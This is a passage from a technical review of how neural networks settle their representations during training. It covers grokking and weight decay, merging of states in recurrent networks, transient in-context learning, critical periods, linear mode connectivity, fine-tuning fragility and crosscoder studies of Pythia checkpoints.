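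Memorisation becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because each new example needs more storage. The general circuit handles new examples at no extra cost. To take invented numbers, suppose that storing 1,000 answers requires weights of size 8 and storing 4,000 requires 16, while the general circuit requires 10 in both cases. The penalties for storage are then 32α and 128α, against 50α for the general circuit. Storage is cheaper for the small set and the general circuit for the large one, so there is a critical dataset size somewhere between them. Grokking also requires that the network learn the general circuit more slowly than it memorises. In a simulation where both developed equally fast, Varma and colleagues found no delay. (Efficiency here is about the size of the weights, whereas the local learning coefficient is about how freely they can vary.)

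The best evidence for the theory comes from two effects that it predicted before anyone had reported them. In the first, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking, they continued training a network that had already grokked, but on a dataset below the critical size. The network went back to memorising and its test accuracy collapsed. In the second, a network trained on a dataset close to the critical size improved late, but only to 83% test accuracy. Ungrokking shows that even a complete, correct algorithm does not always become fixed, since further training can remove it if the dataset is too small.

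Nanda and colleagues' results mostly fit this theory. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. In a typical run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the general circuit did not form. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could replace weight decay. The networks generalised immediately when the training set contained at least 60% of all questions, but did not generalise within 40,000 epochs when it contained 10% or 20%. Networks learning addition modulo 53 fit the theory less well. They generalised only after the researchers made weight decay five times stronger, although the critical size should not depend on its strength. Longer training with the weaker setting might have had the same effect.

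Work from 2026 has made the role of weight decay more precise:

- Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved the late phase of training exactly for linear models. With weak decay λ, learning rate η and momentum β, the delay scales as (1 − β)/(ηλ), so halving the decay doubles the wait. The delay in modular-addition runs followed the predicted scaling.
- *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay as a threshold for the formation of the wave structure.
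- *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23 across learning rates and decay strengths. Some ended in memorisation and some in grokking. Others fitted the training questions and later lost them again, or never fitted them. Its example of this forgetting has about ten times the weight decay of its grokking example, though the learning rates differ too.
- According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), Manir and Rupa also found that too much decay stops the useful representation from forming.

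Gning and Dohmatob (2026) prove in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* that grokking can happen without weight decay, which limits the explanation more seriously. Their model, which is much simpler than a transformer, predicts a label from one reliable but faint feature of size ε and many irrelevant features that match some training labels by chance. The model fits the irrelevant features quickly but needs a time of order 1/ε to learn the reliable one. Weight decay, λ, only reduces the reliable feature's final contribution, which is 1 − λ/(εq), or zero if that is negative. Here q is the share of label variation that the irrelevant features cannot fit. With ε = 0.01 and q = 0.1, a decay of 0.0001 leaves a contribution of 0.9 and a decay of 0.001 leaves none. A late rise in test accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network found a more efficient circuit.

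### Internal states that merge

An algorithm can also emerge when similar representations become identical. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks on the streaming parity task. In this task, a network reads a sequence of zeros and ones and outputs 1 if the number of ones so far is odd, and 0 if it is even. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal vector, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), from which it computes its output. Although the training sequences had at most ten symbols, a trained network was correct on sequences of 10,000.

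If two sequences lead to the same internal vector, the network will respond identically to any continuation of them. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore treated the vector after each sequence as a state, and merged states that were nearly identical. If the number of states stops growing, the result is a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states, a rule for moving between them and an output for each. Parity needs only two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged.

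Early in training, the network had few states. It then developed a separate state for almost every training sequence, in a branching tree that amounts to memorisation. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge until the automaton was finite, and the loss on longer sequences of every length dropped at the same time. In all 103,460 pairs that merged, the two states matched on every possible future output. The average distance between states never fell, so the merging was not a side effect of the whole space shrinking. The final automaton still had more than two states, but a standard procedure for removing redundant states reduced it to "even" and "odd".

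What they derived mathematically is narrower. It adapts the two-input theory from their 2024 paper to recurrent networks, and so concerns only two states that are already close together. Suppose both need the same output and only one gives it. Moving the other state towards the correct one also moves its output in the right direction, so reducing the error can pull the two together. Their final squared distance is

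‖Δh‖² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

B is zero only if the two sequences require the same output after every continuation in the training data. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with N, the number of those continuations. When B is zero, the two halves cancel and the states merge if A is negative, but the states stay apart if A is positive, even though they play the same role.

For starting weights of scale G < 1, A is negative roughly when N·G^(n−m) exceeds a constant, where m is the length of the shorter sequence and n is the length of the shortest continuation. Merging should therefore need enough data, small enough starting weights and long enough sequences, and all three thresholds appeared in the experiments. The derivation does not prove that a whole network must become a finite automaton. Some pairs that met the conditions also never merged, perhaps because they never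 came close to each other.

Gradient descent can simplify a network without weight decay, since neither the theory nor the experiment used it. The result is also fixed in a stronger sense than the addition circuit, because once the automaton is finite, the network keeps returning to the same few internal vectors however long the sequence is. Transformers may not work this way. In one trained on modular subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe found that attention patterns merged, but they found no clear merging among the hidden representations.

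### In-context learning that appears and then fades

Ungrokking required a change of dataset, but a learned strategy in a small transformer can also disappear while the training data stay the same. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with two attention layers on short sequences. Each sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a third character for the network to label. One of the first two characters always belonged to the same class as the third, and every class kept its label throughout training.

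A network can solve this by in-context learning, which means finding the matching character among the examples in its input and copying the label next to it. It can also store the labels in its weights. To tell the two strategies apart, Singh and colleagues swapped the labels in the input, so that copying would give the swapped label and using the weights would give the original. Early in training the network copied. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, and after that the network gave the label stored in its weights. The stored labels only helped it choose between the labels in the input, since accuracy was barely above chance when the correct label was missing from the input.

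Most of the network's mechanism stayed the same when it switched strategies. In both strategies, heads in layer 2 attend to one of the labels and copy it to the output. During in-context learning, heads in layer 1 attend to the previous token, which attaches information about each character to the label after it. Later they attend to their own token instead, and layer 2 selects the label it associates with the third character. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining weights from different checkpoints. Inserting the final layer 2 into earlier checkpoints taken after the initial jump in performance hardly changed their behaviour, but freezing the weights up to layer 1 prevented the switch.

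The shared layer also explains why copying appeared at all. On data that only copying could solve, networks got stuck on a long plateau, but they learned quickly when the researchers gave them layer 2 from a finished run. In ordinary training, the slow development of the memory strategy helps to build the layer that copying needs. Copying then develops faster, but the two strategies need layer 1 to do different things, and memory eventually achieves the lower loss. Singh and colleagues reduced this to an equation for four learned vectors a, b, c and d:

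loss = (E₁ + μ) · E₂ + α‖a ⊗ d‖²

Copying uses a, b and c and has error E₁, while memory uses d, b and c and has error E₂. The vectors b and c represent the shared layer, and α sets how strongly a and d compete. The faster strategy stays if μ is zero, but if μ is positive, even perfect copying leaves some loss, so training eventually drives a to zero.

This suggested a way to make copying last. Singh and colleagues made the matching character an exact duplicate of the third character, instead of a different drawing from the same class. Copying then persisted, including in transformers with 12 layers. With the original data, layer 2 had settled while the algorithm that used it was still changing, the reverse of Pythia-160m, where the heads changed but the algorithm remained. Tests on ordinary training sequences would have missed the switch, because both strategies label those sequences correctly.

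### What full readability buys, and where it may not apply

Nanda and colleagues could state exactly which frequencies the network should depend on, delete them and check the effect on all 12,769 possible questions. They could also separate stored answers from computed ones within the same set of logits, which an accuracy score cannot do. This took a lot of manual work, and they point out that their measures are specific to small networks on one task. The measures would not make sense for a task without frequencies.

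Grokking depends on the conditions of these experiments. When Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add five-digit numbers, using new random examples at every step, training and test loss fell together. With only 700 fixed examples, a clear gap opened between the two losses. A language model that sees most of its text only once or a few times is closer to the first case. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that Liu and colleagues also found grokking beyond algorithmic tasks.

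The addition network can also use all its weights for one problem, so weight decay can remove whatever that problem does not need. In a large language model, a component that is redundant for addition may be needed for something else, and several partial methods could survive side by side. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan cite studies that found more than one algorithm for arithmetic even in small networks. Reading one network in full therefore does not show which algorithm another will use, and a model that has learned to multiply without writing out the steps has to be examined separately.

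## Experiments that disturb training to find when change becomes hard

Watching an ordinary training run can show that a representation has stopped changing, but not how it would respond to a disturbance. To find out, researchers corrupt the data for a while and then restore it, copy the network partway through training and train the copies differently, or switch to a new task. Repeating a disturbance at different points in training shows when its effects stop being reversible.

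Three claims about a settled representation are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence:

- It no longer changes. Comparing checkpoints from one ordinary run is enough to show this.
- It cannot be changed. Someone has to try to change it and fail, and the failure only covers the data, learning rate and length of training they tried.
- Changing it damages something else. Here the representation does change, and the network gets worse at other things as a result.

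The general circuit in Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiment, for example, had stopped changing but could still be changed.

### Blurred images and critical periods

Kittens that have one eye covered early in life can permanently lose vision in it, while the same treatment later does much less harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar critical period in artificial networks. They trained a convolutional network to sort small photographs into ten classes. For the first part of training, they shrank each image from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. Then they switched to the original images and trained for another 160 epochs.

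If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one trained only on sharp images, and its final error was up to three times as high. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs and only its starting point varied. It did the most harm at around epoch 30, during the early phase of fast learning, and little or none once accuracy had levelled off.

Networks recovered fully, however, from a period of training on upside-down images or shuffled labels. Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them, perhaps because a network learns from blurred images that fine detail does not exist, but learns nothing about images from noise.

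The learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, so by epoch 100 it was below 5% of its starting value. That alone would make late changes difficult, but Achille and colleagues also found a critical period, a longer one, when they kept the learning rate constant.

### Fisher information in the weights

To see what had changed inside the network, Achille and colleagues estimated the Fisher information in its weights, which measures how strongly the outputs depend on them. If p_w(y|x) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to label y for image x, the Fisher information matrix is

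F = E[∇_w log p_w(y|x) · ∇_w log p_w(y|x)ᵀ]

where the average runs over the training images and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. A small change δw in the weights shifts those predictions by an amount proportional to δwᵀFδw. The full matrix is too large to compute, so they tracked the sum of its diagonal entries.

This sum rose steeply while the network was learning fast, then fell once accuracy was improving only slowly. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. Achille and colleagues interpret the fall as the network discarding redundant connections and losing its ability to reorganise. However, Fisher information can also fall just because a network becomes more confident. For a single weight w, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), the Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

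The layer-by-layer measurements are stronger evidence. In normal training, most of the information was in the middle layers. After 100 epochs of blur, it was concentrated nearer the output, and it stayed there after the blur ended. If the blur ended earlier, some of it moved back toward the middle layers.

### Why an early disturbance can last

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, reproduced critical periods in networks with no non-linear steps and a constant learning rate. Their first model adds the outputs of two separate stacks of layers, A and B, which play the part of two eyes. Suppose the data contain a pattern of size s, each stack has D layers, and all the layers within a stack start out equally strong. Then the strength u_A of the pattern in stack A follows

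du_A/dt = D · u_A^(2 − 2/D) · (s − u_A − u_B)/τ

and u_B follows the matching equation. With a single stack and D = 2, this is the equation that Saxe and colleagues solved.

Both stacks learn from the same remaining error, s − u_A − u_B. If A learns the whole pattern while B is blocked, B has no error left to learn from when the block ends. A head start matters more in deeper stacks. With two layers, the ratio of their strengths stays constant, so if A is twice as strong when B starts learning, A ends up with two thirds of the pattern. With three layers and s = 1, if A starts at 0.002 and B at 0.001, A ends up with about 97% of it.

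In a simulation with four layers per stack, blocking B for the first 150 epochs left A with every pattern. A block of the same length from epoch 400 affected only the four weakest patterns, which neither stack had learned yet, and one from epoch 750 had almost no effect. The final outputs were the same in all three cases, so a test of behaviour would have shown a full recovery even though the early block had permanently determined which components produced those outputs.

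To study a lasting loss of accuracy, Kleinman and colleagues used a different task, in which a network is given 2,000 of the 10,000 entries in a table and must fill in the rest. They trained it first on a table built from ten independent patterns, then on one built from five. A long first phase made the final answers worse, and more so in deeper networks, but did not affect a network with one layer. This is probably because many different tables fit the same 2,000 entries, so the network could fit those from the second table while keeping patterns left over from the first.

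With 4,000 entries, the network ended up with exactly five patterns however long the first phase had lasted, so the damage that looked permanent with 2,000 entries was reversible with more data. Achille and colleagues wrote that no amount of further training could overcome their blur deficit, but they based that conclusion on one set of images and a limited number of extra epochs.

### Branching a run

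Training also contains randomness of its own, because the network sees its examples in a random order. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used this to ask when the outcome of a run is decided. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random alterations to the images. Then they tested networks along the straight line between the two sets of final weights,

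W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

for 30 values of α from 0 to 1. The barrier is the highest error along this line minus the average error of the two ends. If it was below two percentage points, they counted the copies as linearly connected.

Two copies of a network that work equally well can easily fail this test. Suppose one hidden unit detects edges and another detects colours in the first copy, and the units swap roles in the second. Halfway between the copies, each unit has an average of the edge and colour weights and may detect neither.

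When Frankle and colleagues branched from the very start, only the smallest network passed. For the others, error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing. All of them passed when the branching came later:

| Network | Images | Share of training before the copies stay connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | handwritten digits | 0% |
| VGG-16 | small photographs | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | small photographs | 3% |
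| Inception-v3 | ImageNet photographs | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs | 20% |

These figures use error on test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 passed later, and Inception-v3 did not pass at any branching point tested. Copies made later have less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the experiment for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with a full-length run after each branching point. The results were indistinguishable from the original ones.

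Linear connection shows that the region of weight space where the networks would finish was already settled, at least with respect to changes in data order. Learning was not over, since at least 80% of training remained and the weights kept moving. Branching with a different dataset or task could give a different result.

*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) describes a proof that networks which cannot be linearly connected work by different mechanisms. As the swapped units show, this can hold only after matching units that have the same role. Networks that can be linearly connected may still work by different mechanisms. The paper also mentions a 2022 study of how connectivity develops in pretrained language models. Frankle and colleagues' percentages come only from image classifiers and may not apply to language models.

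### Long pretraining can make a language model fragile

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of general text, then fine-tune it on a smaller, specialised dataset. Each fine-tuning run disturbs the pretrained network, and researchers can use saved checkpoints to apply the same disturbance at different points in pretraining.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the model's scores kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and by about 2% on ARC, a set of science questions. It was roughly level with a checkpoint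 trained on half as many tokens. The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens.

Models with 7 billion weights showed no such decline when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so they may not have trained long enough for the decline to begin.

In smaller models with 15 to 90 million weights, Springer and colleagues replaced fine-tuning with random noise added to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Their explanation uses the linear networks in which training learns patterns one at a time, largest first. Learning a pattern of size σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also requires larger weights, which amplify the noise. Overall, the loss after adding noise changes by at least

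(2dγ² − σ)σ

where d is the number of dimensions and γ the strength of the noise. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a pattern of size 1 lowers the noisy loss by 0.5, but learning one of size 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Late in training only small patterns are left, so each new one can cost more in fragility than it adds in accuracy.

These models are "harder to fine-tune" in the sense that fine-tuning damages abilities they already had. They are almost the opposite of fixed, because fine-tuning changes them readily. Loss of plasticity, in contrast, means that a network becomes worse at learning anything new. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, cite several studies in which image models lost plasticity over repeated rounds of training on new data. Springer and colleagues list the causes that other researchers have proposed, including growing weights, inactive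 features and high curvature of the loss. Remedies include resetting some of the weights or pulling them back towards their starting values.

The two problems can occur together. OLMo-1B also got worse at instruction following, the skill that fine-tuning was meant to teach. But when Springer and colleagues trained it to handle images, it learned the new task as well as before and got worse only at some older tasks.

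### Is the learning rate to blame?

A simple approximation separates two causes of forgetting. In Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a change Δ in the weights raises the pretraining loss by about

½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights move and κ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Fine-tuning can therefore do more damage either because it moves the weights further or because the pretrained model sits in a more sharply curved region.

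The learning rate affects this curvature. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h is larger than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last and the weights leave the bowl. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of sharply curved regions, and lowering it lets training enter them. Language models are trained with more complicated optimisers, so the exact threshold may not apply.

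Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, 2026) argue that this explains much of Springer and colleagues' result, since developers normally lower the learning rate as pretraining proceeds. SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, is a useful test because its learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and fell only near the end. Its sensitivity to noise was flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply when the rate dropped, as did forgetting after fine-tuning.

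Rofin and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning rotated the main directions of activity in the residual stream. For SmolLM3-3B, the rotation was about the same at every checkpoint until the learning rate fell, and then it rose sharply. Fine-tuning moved representations most easily in the final checkpoints, although these had trained the longest. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, because they did not control how these models were trained.

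Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, keeping the learning rate constant in some and lowering it in others. The constant-rate models were worse at predicting text, but after fine-tuning they beat the best of the others by 0.3 points at the smaller size and 1.1 at the larger. The advantage was 0.7 points for a smaller model trained on 2 trillion tokens. These gains are modest, but they show that a model that predicts text better after pretraining is not always better after fine-tuning.

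The learning rate is probably not the whole explanation. In Springer and colleagues' small models, the learning rate fell to zero in every run, yet longer runs produced more fragile models, though they also spent more steps at low learning rates. Watts and colleagues, who include Springer and two of his co-authors, tried to reduce the curvature directly with sharpness-aware minimisation. This method computes each update from a point slightly uphill of the current weights, which steers training towards flatter regions. In a model with 60 million weights and 192 billion training tokens, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.1 with this method and 0.5 without it, for the same success on the new task. With the usual optimiser, extra pretraining eventually made forgetting worse on three of the five datasets, whereas the flatter models kept improving over the same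 range. Training on more tokens therefore doesn't inevitably make a model fragile, at least at this size.

Stronger weight decay during pretraining can also improve results after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues found this in models with up to 4 billion weights when they raised decay above the usual 0.1. For a model trained on 140 tokens per weight, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss of the values they tried, but 0.3 gave the best results on later reasoning tasks. Stronger decay also made different classes of input easier to separate with a linear probe, so settings that make a model easier to retrain can also make its representations easier to read.

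## Language models observed at saved checkpoints

Most of the disturbance experiments required control over the training run. For a few open language models, anyone can download checkpoints and see what changed during undisturbed training. Tigges and colleagues used such checkpoints to study how circuits change. Earlier studies of how mechanisms develop had used toy models or small text encoders, some of them trained on at most 50 million tokens, and found that components seemed to stay constant once they had formed. The Pythia models they studied were trained on 300 billion tokens, which leaves far more time for components to change.

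### Finding a circuit at every checkpoint

Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Besides the tasks with the two names and the war years, they tested pronouns ("So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" should continue with "he") and verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"). They paired each sentence with a similar one that pushes the model towards a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet".

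Activation patching could measure how much each connection matters, but it needs a separate forward pass for every connection, which is too slow for this many checkpoints. The researchers therefore estimated all the effects together. If a connection carries the activation a on the normal sentence and a′ on its partner, its score is

score = (a′ − a) · (average slope of the performance measure with respect to a)

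where the average covers several points on the way from one input to the other. A slope from the starting point alone can mislead. Suppose performance is an S-shaped function of a, and the normal sentence sits on the flat top of the S. The slope there is almost zero, so the connection would score almost nothing, even though going all the way to a′ would change the answer. The average includes the steep part of the curve.

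They then ranked the connections by the size of their scores to find the smallest circuit that performed well enough. The circuit may still be incomplete, because there is no definitive way to check that it includes everything relevant. Circuits from early checkpoints, where the model performs poorly, generally mean little.

### Heads that appear early and later change places

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it, so after "Harry Potter" has appeared once, a second "Harry" leads to "Potter". In most Pythia models, these heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training, and the models gained the ability to choose a later year immediately afterward. Heads that turn "11" into "12" appeared at about the same time. Heads that copy the correct name appeared between 2 and 8 billion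 tokens, during or just before the period when performance on the name task rose.

Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any sooner. On the name task, models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights learned about as slowly as Pythia-160m. Tigges and colleagues suggest that there is a limit to how fast the necessary heads can form, whatever the model's size. All the Pythia models also trained on the same data, so each had the same number of chances to learn a given pattern.

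They used Jaccard similarity to measure how much whole circuits changed. This is the number of components that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 components each, with 15 in common, score 15/25, or 0.6. Circuits were generally more stable in larger models and fluctuated most in the two smallest. They became more like the final circuit as training went on, but components kept entering and leaving, and the pronoun circuit changed significantly even late in training.

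The algorithm was steadier. The researchers tested this only on the name task, whose mechanism earlier work had described best. They counted a head as performing a role only if it passed a test for that role and disabling it hurt performance. The same three steps remained important in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, with small differences. For example, Pythia-160m relies on induction heads to detect the repeated name, while the larger models also use heads that detect duplicates.

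In this task, the model works out which name is repeated, without writing it down, before it copies the other name. The answer kept depending on that result for the rest of training, even when different attention heads took over the copying. But the scores do not show whether the model encoded the result in the same way throughout.

### One dictionary for all checkpoints

To find out how the encoding changes, researchers have to recognise the same feature in different checkpoints. A sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint produces a list of candidate features. Another, trained on the next checkpoint, produces a separate list in a different order, and it may divide up the concepts differently. A crosscoder avoids this problem by using one list for all checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, built one as follows:

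1. They ran the same text through every checkpoint t and recorded the activation h_t at the same token and layer.
2. They gave each checkpoint its own encoder matrix E_t. The crosscoder adds the encoders' outputs together and sets weak values to zero, which gives one shared sparse list, z = σ(Σ_t E_t h_t + b).
3. They also gave each checkpoint its own decoder D_t, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activation from the shared list, ĥ_t = D_t z + c_t.
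4. They trained all the matrices together to minimise Σ_t ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖² + λ Σ_t Σ_i Ω(z_i · ‖d_{i,t}‖), where d_{i,t} is the column of D_t that belongs to feature i.

The direction of d_{i,t} shows how checkpoint t encodes the feature, and its length indicates how strongly. Suppose entry i of the list equals 3 on every plural noun, but the checkpoint at step 256 doesn't yet distinguish plurals. Adding 3d_{i,t} to that checkpoint's reconstruction would make it less accurate and increase the penalty in the second term, so training shrinks the column towards zero. The column stays long for a later checkpoint that does encode plurals.

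Ge and colleagues checked this interpretation by training a separate linear probe on each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. Longer columns were associated with lower probe errors, with an average correlation of −0.87, so column length is a good guide to how easily a probe can read the feature at that checkpoint.

### The turn near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues studied the middle layers of Pythia-160m and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. Some features already existed in the randomly initialized models. These features weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, when each model had seen about 2.1 billion tokens. Induction heads appeared at roughly the same point in Tigges and colleagues' circuits.

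Before step 1,000, the models mostly learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow it. Most features started to form only after the loss had fallen close to the lowest value that these statistics alone allow.

The features' directions changed at the same time. For most features, the decoder column before step 1,000 was nearly perpendicular to the one after. The columns then rotated slowly, and at the end of training they still had a clearly positive cosine with their directions just after step 1,000. This similarity is unlikely to be chance, because two random directions in Pythia-160m's 768-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of only about ±0.04.

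Much of the turn could be new features forming rather than established features changing direction. The averages cover features that mostly began to form around step 1,000, so their columns were probably short before then, and the direction of a very short column may be little more than noise. The slow rotation afterwards is better evidence that directions move, but it may not affect the computation, because the whole residual stream could be rotating together, as in Elhage and colleagues' argument.

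Most features lasted once they had formed. Ge and colleagues found that most features had a column longer than 0.3 at more than 60% of the checkpoints. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and never disappeared would pass that length at only 66% of them, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000.

More complex features tended to peak later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme), and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak. Timing therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity.

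### How a crosscoder can create or hide change

In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, but induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction heads appeared much earlier in Tigges and colleagues' study. The two studies measured different things, but a known flaw of crosscoders might also contribute to the gap.

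In the smaller model, Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long passages of repeated text. Each existed only during its own period of training and then disappeared abruptly. The researchers searched for features with similar directions and found almost exactly one at every checkpoint after step 2,000, but the total number grew with the size of the crosscoder's dictionary. The model had apparently kept one concept throughout, and the crosscoder had split its history into several features. Ge and colleagues describe this splitting as rare and mostly limited to features that are active very often.

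The same flaw complicates one of their case studies. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark phrases like "near the desk" and the points where they end. The largest contribution to the right answer shifted among three of these later features. The features could have replaced one another as heads do, or the shift could partly reflect the crosscoder splitting one feature.

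Crosscoders may also make training look more continuous than it was. All checkpoints share the list z, so a feature must respond to nearly the same inputs at each one. If a feature for dogs gradually broadened into one for animals, the crosscoder could not represent this as a single feature whose meaning changed. Ge and colleagues also started the crosscoder's training with identical matrices for every checkpoint, which may favour similar directions across checkpoints.

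This bias cannot be overwhelming, since the crosscoder still found nearly perpendicular directions on either side of step 1,000. It also reconstructed the activations about as well as separate autoencoders for each checkpoint did. But the true rotation later in training could be larger than reported.

### From word pieces to grammar

A feature can exist at a checkpoint without contributing to the task of interest. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore tracked how much features contributed to verb agreement. They trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time from Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B, three open models with about a billion weights each. For each feature, they estimated the effect E_t that removing it would have on the choice between the right and wrong verb form at checkpoint t. The feature's share at that checkpoint is

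|E_t| / (|E_1| + |E_2| + |E_3|)

The table gives three examples from Pythia-1B:

| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Nouns made of several words | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, the model's accuracy rose from chance (about 50%) to above 90%. It then stayed level, but the features behind it kept changing. Many of the important features early in training detected particular word pieces, such as "-ans", while later ones detected grammatical groups, such as plural nouns for people, prepositions or nouns formed from verbs. The 4-billion-token and 286-billion-token checkpoints shared many important features, but each also had some that were important only at that checkpoint.

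In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, features also merged across languages. At 6 billion tokens, the model had a main-verb detector that worked only for English. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared considerably more of their most important features for number agreement at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar at both points. Hindi shared fewer, mostly ones that detected punctuation or brackets.

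These results depend on people's judgement about what each feature detects, and the effects are estimated from slopes. A share of 1.00 at a single checkpoint might also mean that the crosscoder split one lasting feature into several. Bayazit and colleagues found continuing change without the crosscoder too, when they directly compared the middle-layer activations of different checkpoints. In OLMo-1B, these activations were still changing up to 3 trillion tokens, although accuracy had mostly levelled off at 33 billion.

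### Measuring the complexity of each attention head

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed the components of a transformer without using a dictionary of features. They calculated the local learning coefficient λ, which is low when weights can vary freely without changing the loss, for one attention head at a time, keeping all other weights fixed. Their estimate is

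λ̂ = nβ(E[ℓ(w)] − ℓ(w*))

where w* stands for the trained weights, ℓ for the loss and n for the number of examples. The average E covers random small changes to the head, and β sets how strongly the random movement avoids weights with a high loss. If λ̂ is high, the head needs to be specified precisely, which suggests that it stores a lot of information.

The model was a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Earlier work, which gave its results in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, had divided its training into five stages:

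1. The model learns which token tends to follow which.
2. It learns longer common sequences, including some with gaps.
3. It forms heads that attend to the previous token.
4. It forms induction heads.
5. It converges.

The heads had similar values of λ̂ at first, but their curves later diverged. When Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by how they changed during training, the groups matched the types of head they had identified from behaviour. In the second layer, induction heads and a head that matches brackets ended with low values, while heads that memorise common sequences ended with high ones. This makes sense if a simple rule takes less information to specify than a long list of sequences.

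Calculating λ̂ on computer code revealed finer specialisation. At the end of training, two induction heads had almost identical values on general text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Removing that head did the most damage to more structural predictions, involving punctuation and special characters. Code may therefore have shaped this head more than the other.

The estimate assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Nobody knows the true values for transformers, so Wang and colleagues trust how the heads rank more than the estimated values. Their model is also much smaller than most of the Pythia models, and a longer run might show role changes like those Tigges and colleagues found.

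### Whether different examples use the same circuit

Tigges and colleagues described each task at each checkpoint with a single circuit, which leaves open how much the individual sentences have in common. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a separate circuit for every example. They scored all attention heads and MLPs on example i and kept the top K%, which form the circuit C_i. The task's circuit S_P then contains every component that appears in at least a proportion P of the example circuits. Their measure of consistency is the average part of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

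Reuse@P = (1/n) · Σ_i |S_P ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

where n is the number of examples. Suppose each example's circuit has 27 components, and on average 12 of them also belong to S_P. Reuse is then 12/27, or 44%.

In five finished models with 2 to 4 billion weights, median reuse across models and tasks was 88.6% with K = 10% and P = 50%. When the researchers built circuits from individual MLP neurons, median reuse was only 3.9%.

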